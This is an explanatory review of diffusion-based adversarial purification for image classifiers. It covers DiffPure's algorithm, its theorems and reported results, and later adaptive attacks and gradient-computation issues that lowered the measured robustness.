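# Diffusion-based adversarial purification and the attacks that re-measured its robustness

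## Adversarial examples, purification and adaptive attacks

Diffusion-based adversarial purification defends image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. It adds random noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a type of neural network best known for generating pictures) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Any small alteration an attacker has hidden in the image should disappear along with the noise. The first results, from 2022, looked very good. Since then, several research groups have attacked such defences with better methods and measured lower robustness, and part of the dispute is about how to measure robustness.

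### What an attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Given an image x with true label y and a classifier c, the attacker looks for a change δ such that c(x + δ) ≠ y. The size of δ may not exceed ε, the perturbation budget. Two budgets are common on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. Under ℓ∞ 8/255, each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Under ℓ2 0.5, the Euclidean length of δ may not exceed 0.5, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

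A person can barely see a change of 8/255 to an image. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly when nobody attacks, was 92%. A simple iterative attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced its robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under a stated attack, to 0%.

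Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one who knows the network's architecture and weights and every detail of the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the actual draws. An adaptive attack is one designed with this knowledge against a particular defence.

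The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) the update is

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y) )

Here L is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction and discards the gradient's magnitude, α is the step size (2/255 is typical), and Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge of the budget. The attacker repeats the step, sometimes thousands of times.

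An evaluator can choose PGD's settings badly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes this choice by running four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

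All of these attacks are searches, so they can miss adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier keeps 60% robust accuracy under some attack. For the other 40% of images, the attack has found a working adversarial example. For the 60%, there may be no such example within the budget, or the attack may have failed to find it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, which certified defences aim to provide.

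### Obfuscated gradients

PGD works when the gradient reliably shows how to increase the loss. Athalye and colleagues noticed that many defences appeared strong because they made the gradient unreliable, although adversarial examples still existed. They named this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, where the gradient from one run may mislead on the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence applies a network repeatedly to its own output, which amounts to running one extremely deep network.

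They also supplied remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a preprocessing step g that the attacker cannot usefully differentiate. The attacker runs the image through g as usual, but when computing the gradient replaces g with something simpler. Since a purifier's output closely resembles its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

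The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original one. The direction is slightly off at each step, but the errors tend to matter less over many steps. To deal with randomness, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which means running the defence several times on the same image and following the average gradient.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 with claimed but unproven white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

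How would an evaluator notice the problem? The same paper lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model beats a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

A defence can show none of these symptoms and still have bad gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but treating it as a sufficient test became common. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in evaluations of defences that inject noise.

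### Purifiers before diffusion

A purifier is a generative model meant to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before it reaches a classifier. It learns from clean images alone, so it requires no knowledge of the attack, and it can protect a classifier that is already in use. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on newly generated adversarial examples.

PixelDefend, from Song and colleagues, was an early purification defense. They proposed that adversarial examples lie where the distribution of training images has low probability. They trained a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from those before it, and used it to replace each value in an image, in order, with the most probable one within a small range of the original. With an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, this gave 46% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. They also tried to attack the whole pipeline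 by backpropagating through the purification, but the gradients vanished, the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals, and 100 images took about ten hours. Song and colleagues took this as evidence that such examples are hard to find, whereas Athalye and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to the vanishing gradients. They replaced the purifier with the identity function on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%, though they used a newer version of the PixelCNN, for which a trained model was available.

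Defense-GAN proved harder to attack. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generator G that turns a short random vector z into an image. To purify x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten starting points, and classifies G(z) instead of x. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, four classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under a strong white-box attack. They attributed this to the search, because an attacker has to backpropagate through all 200 steps. But the attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should have succeeded nearly every time. Its failure to do so is one of the five warning signs.

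Athalye and colleagues first avoided the loop by searching over z for images that G can produce and that the classifier gets wrong. They found one for every image they tried. A perfect Defense-GAN would return such images unchanged and so would have no robustness. The actual defence searches imperfectly and changes these images slightly, which is often enough for the classifier to get them right. Using BPDA, they still reduced its accuracy to 55%. Any remaining robustness seems to come more from the imperfect search than from the principle behind the defence.

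Energy-based models came next. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, trained a network U that assigns low energy to realistic images, and purified by repeating the Langevin update

x_{k+1} = x_k − (τ²/2) ∇U(x_k) + τ z_k

where τ is a step size and z_k is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step nudges the image towards lower energy and shakes it a little. Up to about 100 steps gave almost no protection, so Hill and colleagues used 1,500. On CIFAR-10 clean accuracy was 84.12%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.90% under BPDA combined with EOT. Adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison scored between 45.8% and 62.5%. The evaluation was a serious one: a pass over the test set took two and a half days on four graphics cards. It still used the identity in place of the gradient through those 1,500 steps.

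Hill and colleagues also had to decide when an attack on a randomized defense has succeeded, since the predicted label can change from run to run. With about ten purifications per image, they found that the predicted label varied for many images, although the average over 150 purifications was consistently right. They therefore used 15 purifications to build the attack and 150 to confirm each apparent success. Athalye and colleagues had sometimes used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The choice of rule can change the measured robust accuracy even if the attack stays the same.

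Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, got rid of most of the steps. Their method, adaptive denoising purification (ADP), trains a score network s directly for denoising. Take a clean image x, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x̃, and train s to minimise

‖x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x‖²

averaged over images and noise. The network thus learns the correction that leads from a noisy image back to the clean one. A standard result, Tweedie's formula, which *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses in its account of purification, identifies the best possible s: it is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, known as the score. Following it leads towards more probable images.

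ADP adds noise with σ = 0.25, takes a few steps along the score, and averages the classifier's output over ten runs. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and its standard deviation is about eight times the largest change that the 8/255 budget allows to any pixel. It also gives the score network the kind of input it was trained on. Clean accuracy fell from 95.80% without purification to 86.14%. Some loss is hard to avoid because, as *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) points out, a purifier cannot distinguish adversarial images from clean ones and has to process them all. Robust accuracy, again under BPDA with EOT, was 69.71%, well above that of the adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison.

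In the same table, ADP without the added noise kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. The black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one by almost 30 points, which should have caused some worry. With the noise, SPSA did worse than BPDA, and Yoon and colleagues took this as a point in favour of the noise. It was also possible that the noise had hindered SPSA and that BPDA was weak with or without it.

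### The re-tests of 2022

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that run some optimisation on each input at test time, fitting the attack to each defence. They observed that BPDA was unnecessary for ADP because its purifier consists only of passes through a differentiable score network. An attack using true gradients averaged over 200 random runs cut ADP's robust accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7% in ten steps.

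Of the nine defences, seven alter the image, as ADP does, and two alter the model. The results for those seven on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 are below, with the robust accuracy of the classifier alone for comparison.

| How the defence alters the image | Reported | Re-tested | Bare classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then follows a score network (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
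| Makes predictions agree across two augmented copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Lowers the output of a detector of adversarial inputs | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Lowers a contrastive loss over augmented copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raises the classifier's loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

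Every reported figure was too high. Where the classifier was already robust on its own, the defence did not help and usually did some harm. ADP lost more than half of its claimed robustness, but it still raised an undefended classifier's robustness from 0% to about a third, far more than any other method on the list. However, ADP took 176 times as long as the classifier alone, and its robustness was still well short of what good adversarial training achieves.

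Some of the original evaluations contained simple errors. Several teams ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, then tested the defended version on the outputs. By default, AutoAttack returns an image unaltered when the attack fails. Because the classifier alone was already robust, most of the outputs were clean images. For one defence, built on a differential equation inside the network, keeping the perturbations from failed attacks lowered robust accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

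AutoAttack was designed for fixed classifiers, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard, excludes models that are random or that optimise during inference, so purifiers of this kind have no standard test. Croce and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the full defence with real gradients where possible, to try several approximations otherwise, and to average over the randomness or fix the random seed at each attack step. They add that existing attacks on static models are only a baseline and that each defence needs its own attack.

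### From score networks to diffusion models

A diffusion model extends ADP's ingredients, Gaussian noise and a score network, to a whole range of noise levels. The forward process turns a clean image x gradually into noise:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 at time t = 0 to nearly 0 at the end. The score network s now receives the time t along with the noisy image, so that one network covers every noise level. From its output one can estimate the clean image at once:

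x̂ = ( x(t) + (1 − α(t)) · s(x(t), t) ) / √α(t)

At high noise this estimate is blurry because it averages all the images that could have produced the noisy one, so sampling takes small steps. Each step moves the image slightly towards the estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise. The score network is then run again at a slightly smaller t, and this repeats until t = 0. When the process starts from pure noise, it generates a new image.

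A purifier runs the forward diffusion process on the attacked image x + δ up to a chosen time t*, then denoises back to time 0. At t*, the perturbation has shrunk to √α(t*) · δ, and the added noise has standard deviation √(1 − α(t*)). More noise makes a noisy attacked image harder to tell from a noisy clean one. But as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too large a t* also removes image content the classifier needs, while too small a t* leaves the perturbation in place.

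A diffusion-based purifier is random and runs a large network many times in sequence, so it meets the conditions for two of the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, but they did not include DiffPure, the 2022 defence that made diffusion-based purification well known.

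## DiffPure: the defence and its original evidence

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The defence combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and retrains neither. On CIFAR-10, it scored higher than the earlier purifiers in their comparison. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it also scored higher than the best classifiers adversarially trained without extra data, and it roughly matched them under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

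### The algorithm

DiffPure first runs the forward process up to t* on the incoming image x_a, which may be perturbed. It sets α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), where β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time t. The forward formula gives the noised image at t* in one step, so this part takes almost no compute.

The defence then runs the diffusion process backwards from t* to 0. In continuous time this means solving a stochastic differential equation, an equation whose solution receives a small random push at every instant:

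dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

with time running backwards and dw standing for the random push. A computer solves it in small steps of length Δ:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½ β(t) Δ [x(t) + 2 s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t) Δ) · z

The x(t) in the brackets undoes the shrinking of the image, the score network s removes noise, and z is fresh noise. Nie and colleagues use Δ = 0.001, so a run from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps, each with one call to the score network. The classifier then labels the result.

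DiffPure purifies each image once and uses the resulting label, without a vote over several runs. Both the initial noise and the 100 denoising steps that follow are random, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure resembles *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method. They added its use as a defence and a way to attack that defence with gradients.

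### Two theorems and a trade-off

Why should this remove a perturbation? Nie and colleagues start from the idea that noise destroys fine local structure first, and that an adversarial perturbation is structure of this kind. Their Theorem 3.1 compares two distributions: p, from which clean images come, and q, from which attacked images come. Run the forward process on both for time t and call the results p_t and q_t. The theorem states that

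∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples become easier to tell apart. The proof, which assumes smooth densities with fast-decaying tails, shows that the divergence falls at the rate ½β(t) · D_F(p_t ‖ q_t), where D_F is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Since that average cannot be negative, the divergence cannot rise. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise will "wash out" the perturbation.

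The theorem is correct but weak. It holds for any two smooth distributions, however different, and gives no useful figure for the divergence that remains at a particular t*. It also leaves out labels. If an attacker could swap every cat picture with a dog picture, the overall distribution of images would stay the same and the divergence would be zero, but the classifier would get every cat and dog wrong. A small perturbation budget presumably rules out such a swap, though the theorem does not include one.

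Theorem 3.2 deals with a single image. Assume that the length of the score network's output never exceeds ½C_s. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the purified image x̂(0) satisfies

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_η + γ · C_s

where x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, γ = ½∫₀^{t*} β(s) ds, and C_η = √(2d + 4√(d log(1/η)) + 4 log(1/η)) for an image with d pixel values. The last two terms grow with t*, so too much noise may carry the result far from the original.

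Together, the theorems formalise the trade-off in t*. The bound in Theorem 3.2 is smallest at t* = 0, where the defence returns the attacked image unchanged, so that theorem alone gives no reason to purify. *LoRID* (2024) extends the analysis to discrete-time diffusion models and adds a lower bound on the reconstruction error.

The proof of Theorem 3.2 splits the reverse process into a part without the score network and a part with it. The first part exactly undoes the shrinkage and returns the clean image plus noise and the full perturbation δ, so any removal of the perturbation has to come from the score network.

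### How much the noise hides

One can put numbers into these statements. Nie and colleagues take their CIFAR-10 model from the code for *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), in which β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1095 and α is about 0.896. Dividing the noisy image by √α restores its original brightness and leaves noise with standard deviation

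σ = √((1 − α)/α) ≈ 0.34

This model represents pixel values between −1 and 1 (*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, 2022), so σ is about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale.

The noise level σ is more than five times the largest change the ℓ∞ budget allows to a single pixel value, which is 8/255, or 0.031. But a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can change all of them in a coordinated pattern. If each changes by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the total change is 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, about ten times σ.

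Length is the right comparison because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions. Someone who knows both the clean image and the perturbation δ can decide whether a noisy image contains the perturbation by measuring only how far the image has moved along the direction of δ. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, while the perturbation moves the image by 1.74. A threshold at half that distance gives the wrong answer less than once in a million tries.

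The perturbation is also longer than σ for the other attacks in the DiffPure evaluation. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues use t* = 0.075, which makes σ about 0.13 and the perturbation almost four times σ. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they use t* = 0.15, and a full perturbation of 4/255 is more than 20 times σ because the images have many more pixels.

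So the noise does not hide the perturbation, and the denoiser has to ignore it. Adding enough noise to raise σ to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 would take a t* of about 0.5. That would shrink the image to 28% of its original strength, leaving little to classify in a 32×32 picture.

By the same figures, the theorems guarantee little at t* = 0.1. The KL divergence between an image and its perturbed copy, each with this noise added, is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), or about 52. Averaging over many images can only lower that figure, but Theorem 3.1 does not show by how much. By a standard inequality, the divergence limits the loss of accuracy only if it is below 2. In Theorem 3.2, with η = 0.05 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the middle term alone is about 13.8, eight times the length of the perturbation. The bound therefore allows a purified image to differ from the original by a quarter of the full range at a typical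 pixel.

The final term adds to this. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) writes the score as

−(x(t) − √α(t) · E[x₀]) / (1 − α(t))

where E[x₀] is the average clean image given the noisy one. The numerator shrinks more slowly than the denominator as the noise goes to zero, so scores near t = 0 can be very large, and C_s has to cover the largest. The bound is loose because its proof adds the size of the denoising correction to the size of the noise, when in practice the correction cancels much of the noise.

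### The claim that purified images are natural

A better argument for purification came later in the same year. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, worked out which images the reverse process produces when the score is exact. Started from the attacked image x_a, shrunk by √α but with no noise added, it returns an image x with probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²))

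with the same σ as above. DiffPure adds noise first, so for DiffPure the centre x_a becomes x_a + σε, with ε standard Gaussian noise. The factor p(x) is the density of natural images. Where it is zero the whole product is zero, so the output is always an image that could have come from the natural distribution. The exponential factor favours images close to the input. On this account purification returns the attacked image to the natural distribution, at a point near where it started.

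A natural image can still have the wrong label. Xiao and colleagues therefore worked out when the label survives, for a simplified purifier that always returns the most probable x. Let x₀ be the clean image and x₀′ any image that the classifier labels differently. The label survives if, for every such x₀′,

(x_a − x₀) · (x₀′ − x₀) < σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ½‖x₀′ − x₀‖²

If the two images are equally probable, the logarithm is zero and the condition is that the attacker must move the image more than halfway towards a natural image with another label. An ideal purifier would therefore be hard to fool whenever natural images of different classes lie far apart compared with the budget.

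All of this assumes an exact score. For a trained network, Xiao and colleagues give a further theorem in which the gap between the ideal and actual output distributions equals the network's training error. That error is an average over noisy natural images, but an attacker can choose unusual inputs. Good average performance would carry over to attacked images if noise made them indistinguishable from clean ones, but the calculation above shows that it does not. The attacker can look for perturbations that survive the noise and that the network handles badly, and the theory does not limit the network's error on those inputs.

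Later work questioned the explanation based on shrinking KL divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, object that it lacks substantial experimental support. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, go further, arguing that gradient-based attacks steer the diffusion model itself, so that its outputs follow an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one.

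### The main results

Nie and colleagues attacked the whole defence with AutoAttack. They computed gradients through the reverse process with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing every step. Later evaluations found this method inaccurate for DiffPure. AutoAttack has a standard version and a version for random classifiers, which uses two attacks that average gradients over several runs. Nie and colleagues tried both versions, averaging over 20 runs in the second, and reported the lower accuracy.

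The table compares their results with those of the best adversarially trained classifier that had the same or a similar architecture and used no extra data. The WideResNets and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
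| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 0.075 | 92.68% | 80.60% | 80.86% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.15 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 0.15 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

The advantage is clear for ℓ∞ and absent for ℓ2. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, DiffPure even beat the classifiers trained with extra data.

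These figures come from 512 test images, since attacking the full set would have taken too long. With a sample this small, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. The ±0.39 that Nie and colleagues report for 70.64% is much smaller because, according to the instructions in their published code, the error bars come from repeating the experiment with three random seeds. The sample also seems slightly easy. Of the eleven adversarially trained classifiers they checked at ℓ∞ 8/255, ten scored higher on it than on the full test set, by up to three points. The classifier listed at 65.24% in the table scored 63.44% on the full set. Most of the comparisons use the same images for both results, so the differences are more reliable than the individual figures.

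A more serious problem is that DiffPure and the adversarially trained classifiers did not face equally strong attacks. AutoAttack was built for fixed networks with exact gradients, such as those classifiers. DiffPure purifies inputs through a 100-step random process, so its score depends on how well the adjoint method and 20 random runs approximate the gradient of that process.

### Unseen attacks and older purifiers

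Adversarial training tends to protect against the attack used in training and little else. A purifier is trained without any attacks, so it should protect similarly against all of them. Nie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, keeping t* at 0.125 throughout. They used ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, ℓ2 attacks with a doubled budget of 1, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

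| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure did better on every attack, including those its competitors had trained on, which is probably the strongest argument for purification in the original evidence. Even if better attacks lowered each of DiffPure's figures by 20 points, it would still resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks about equally well, and none of the classifiers trained on a single attack type withstands all three attack types.

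Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with older purifiers using BPDA with EOT, the usual attack on such defences. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 81.40% at t* = 0.1, against 70.01% for the score-based method of Yoon and colleagues and 54.90% for the energy-based method of Hill and colleagues. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, its robust accuracy was 90.63% for detecting eyeglasses with a budget of 16/255, against 75.00% for the best purifier based on another type of generative model. On the harder task of detecting a smile, the figures were 59.12% and 40.40%.

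These comparisons are less informative than they look. DiffPure scored almost 11 points higher under BPDA than under AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 setup, so BPDA is a much weaker attack. Attacks using true gradients had meanwhile reduced the robust accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' method to 33.7%, so its BPDA score was already known to be far too high. A ranking by BPDA could reflect how badly the identity function approximates each purifier's gradient rather than how robust each purifier is.

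### Checks for misleading gradients

Nie and colleagues also looked for signs of obfuscated gradients. They first ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to 0% at ℓ∞ 8/255, then passed the resulting images through DiffPure. Accuracy rose to 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. The purifier evidently removes perturbations made without knowledge of it. Since these perturbations are still detectable in principle after the noise is added, the denoiser must be discarding them, which is consistent with the theory. This test leaves open whether the purifier also removes perturbations designed against the denoiser.

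They then ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, against the full defence. It left 85.42% accuracy, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, and they took this as direct evidence that the defence does not rely on misleading gradients. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a warning sign of misleading gradients, but the absence of that sign proves little. Square Attack compares the classifier's outputs before and after small changes, and random purification makes those comparisons noisy.

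Another test attacked the diffusion model without the classifier, by searching for perturbations that made the purified image differ as much as possible from the input. Accuracy fell only to 85.04%, compared with 75.91% when the same PGD-based attack targeted the whole defence. A smaller drop is to be expected from an attack that ignores the label. The test gives little evidence about whether an attacker can steer the purifier towards a particular wrong class.

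The averaging also looked sufficient, since robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 stopped falling after five runs per gradient and Nie and colleagues used 20. However, averaging removes only random error. If the adjoint method gives a gradient that is wrong in the same way on every run, more runs will not correct it, and robust accuracy will still level off.

In a few cases, the standard version of AutoAttack was stronger than the version designed for random defences. This may partly be because a single successful attack is enough, so each additional attack gives a random defence another chance to fail.

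### Changing the noise and the sampler

Nie and colleagues varied t* to test the trade-off. As t* grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell for all three types of attack. The best values were small, between 0.075 and 0.15. Their text gives the best t* as 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, but their main tables and explanation reverse these values, so the two have probably been swapped. Either way, the best amount of noise depends on the attack, which a defender may not know in advance.

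The ablation with the largest effect concerned the reverse process. For every such stochastic equation there is an ordinary differential equation, with no random pushes, that produces the same distribution of images at each time t:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + s(x, t)] dt

Nie and colleagues swapped this in and kept everything else the same, including the random noise added at the start. Their third option was Langevin sampling, which the older purifiers used, with the same score network evaluated only at t = 0.

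| Reverse process | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Deterministic | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin sampling at t = 0 | 87.36% | 38.54% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed without the random pushes, but robust accuracy dropped by 31 points. The theory does not explain this drop. Both versions add the same noise at the start, so Theorem 3.1 applies equally to both, and with an exact score both turn noisy natural images into natural ones. If the initial noise were what removed the perturbation, the deterministic version should have been nearly as robust.

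Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, arguing that a deterministic path gives the attacker a more predictable target. They also tried adding randomness by drawing a new t* for each image. A narrow range around 0.1 gave 72.14% and a wider one gave 69.21%, but the spreads of 1.45 and 2.74 points are too large for these differences to mean much.

Alternatively, both versions may be about equally robust, and the attack may have worked better on the deterministic one. Later measurements favour this explanation. Liu and colleagues built two purifiers in the DiffPure framework and attacked both with PGD averaged over ten runs. They measured 47.27% with a stochastic reverse process and 42.19% with a deterministic one. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar gap at 100 reverse steps, 45.83% against 41.21%. The deterministic figures are close to the original 39.86%, while the stochastic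 ones are well over 20 points below the original 70.64%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ, but it suggests that most of the original 31-point gap came from a weak attack on the stochastic version.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues more broadly against attributing robustness to randomness. In the defences it examines, a deterministic version was no less robust than the random one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already recommended testing random defences by fixing all the random choices, confirming that the attack succeeds, and then restoring the randomness bit by bit. The deterministic sampler removes only part of the randomness, since the initial noise stays random. A 31-point drop at that stage was a reason to examine the attack more closely.

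### Speed and colour

Nie and colleagues name two limitations of DiffPure. Diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colours. It is also slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 takes 17.14 seconds. They rule out real-time use for this reason, though they expect faster sampling methods to help.

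The same slowness makes testing the defence slow too. Averaging a gradient over 20 runs requires 2,000 passes through the score network before the backward computation begins, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

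## Computing gradients through a random multi-step purifier

To run PGD against DiffPure, an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels of the input image. DiffPure adds noise to the image, runs about 100 denoising steps and passes the result to the classifier. Each of these operations is differentiable, so the chain rule gives a formula for the gradient. Computing it with limited memory and without errors is difficult, and much of the disagreement about these defences comes from how different groups computed it.

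### Four difficulties

Let x_K be the noisy image at t* and x_0 the purified image. Each denoising step computes x_{k−1} = D_k(x_k, z_k), where z_k is fresh noise. If g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_k, the chain rule states that

g_k = (∂D_k/∂x_k)ᵀ g_{k−1}

The classifier gives g_0, and applying the rule K times gives g_K. The forward process multiplies the input image by √α, so the gradient with respect to that image is √α · g_K.

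Memory is the most immediate problem. The derivative of step k depends on the output of every layer of the score network at that step. Automatic differentiation normally stores all these outputs, known as the computation graph, until the backward pass has used them. A purifier with 100 steps must store 100 such graphs at once. Nie and colleagues point out that memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that earlier work on purification avoided the problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients.

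The chain of derivatives is also very long, so the gradient can vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) observes that hundreds of sampling steps, each through a network with tens of layers, amount to one network with thousands of layers.

The third difficulty is randomness. The fourth comes from attempts to save memory, most of which recompute part of the denoising run during the backward pass. If the recomputed images, times or noise differ from the originals, the derivatives are those of a different run.

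### A purifier with a known derivative

A small example makes these problems easier to see. Suppose an "image" is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. At time t the noisy value has variance

v(t) = α(t)s² + 1 − α(t)

and the exact score is −x/v(t). With this score, one can solve DiffPure's reverse equation by hand. The purified value is the noisy value x(t*) multiplied by √α · s²/v(t*), plus random noise that does not depend on the input. Multiplying by the √α from the forward process gives the derivative of the purified value with respect to the input:

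αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

The derivative is the share of the noisy value's variance that comes from the data. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, α is about 0.896. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the derivative is about 0.68 for s = 0.5 and 0.02 for s = 0.05. The purifier therefore keeps about two thirds of a change in a direction where images vary a lot, but removes about 98% of one where they hardly vary.

In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so their average varies widely from image to image and their difference varies little. Purification preserves most of a perturbation that raises both pixels, but removes most of a perturbation that raises one and lowers the other.

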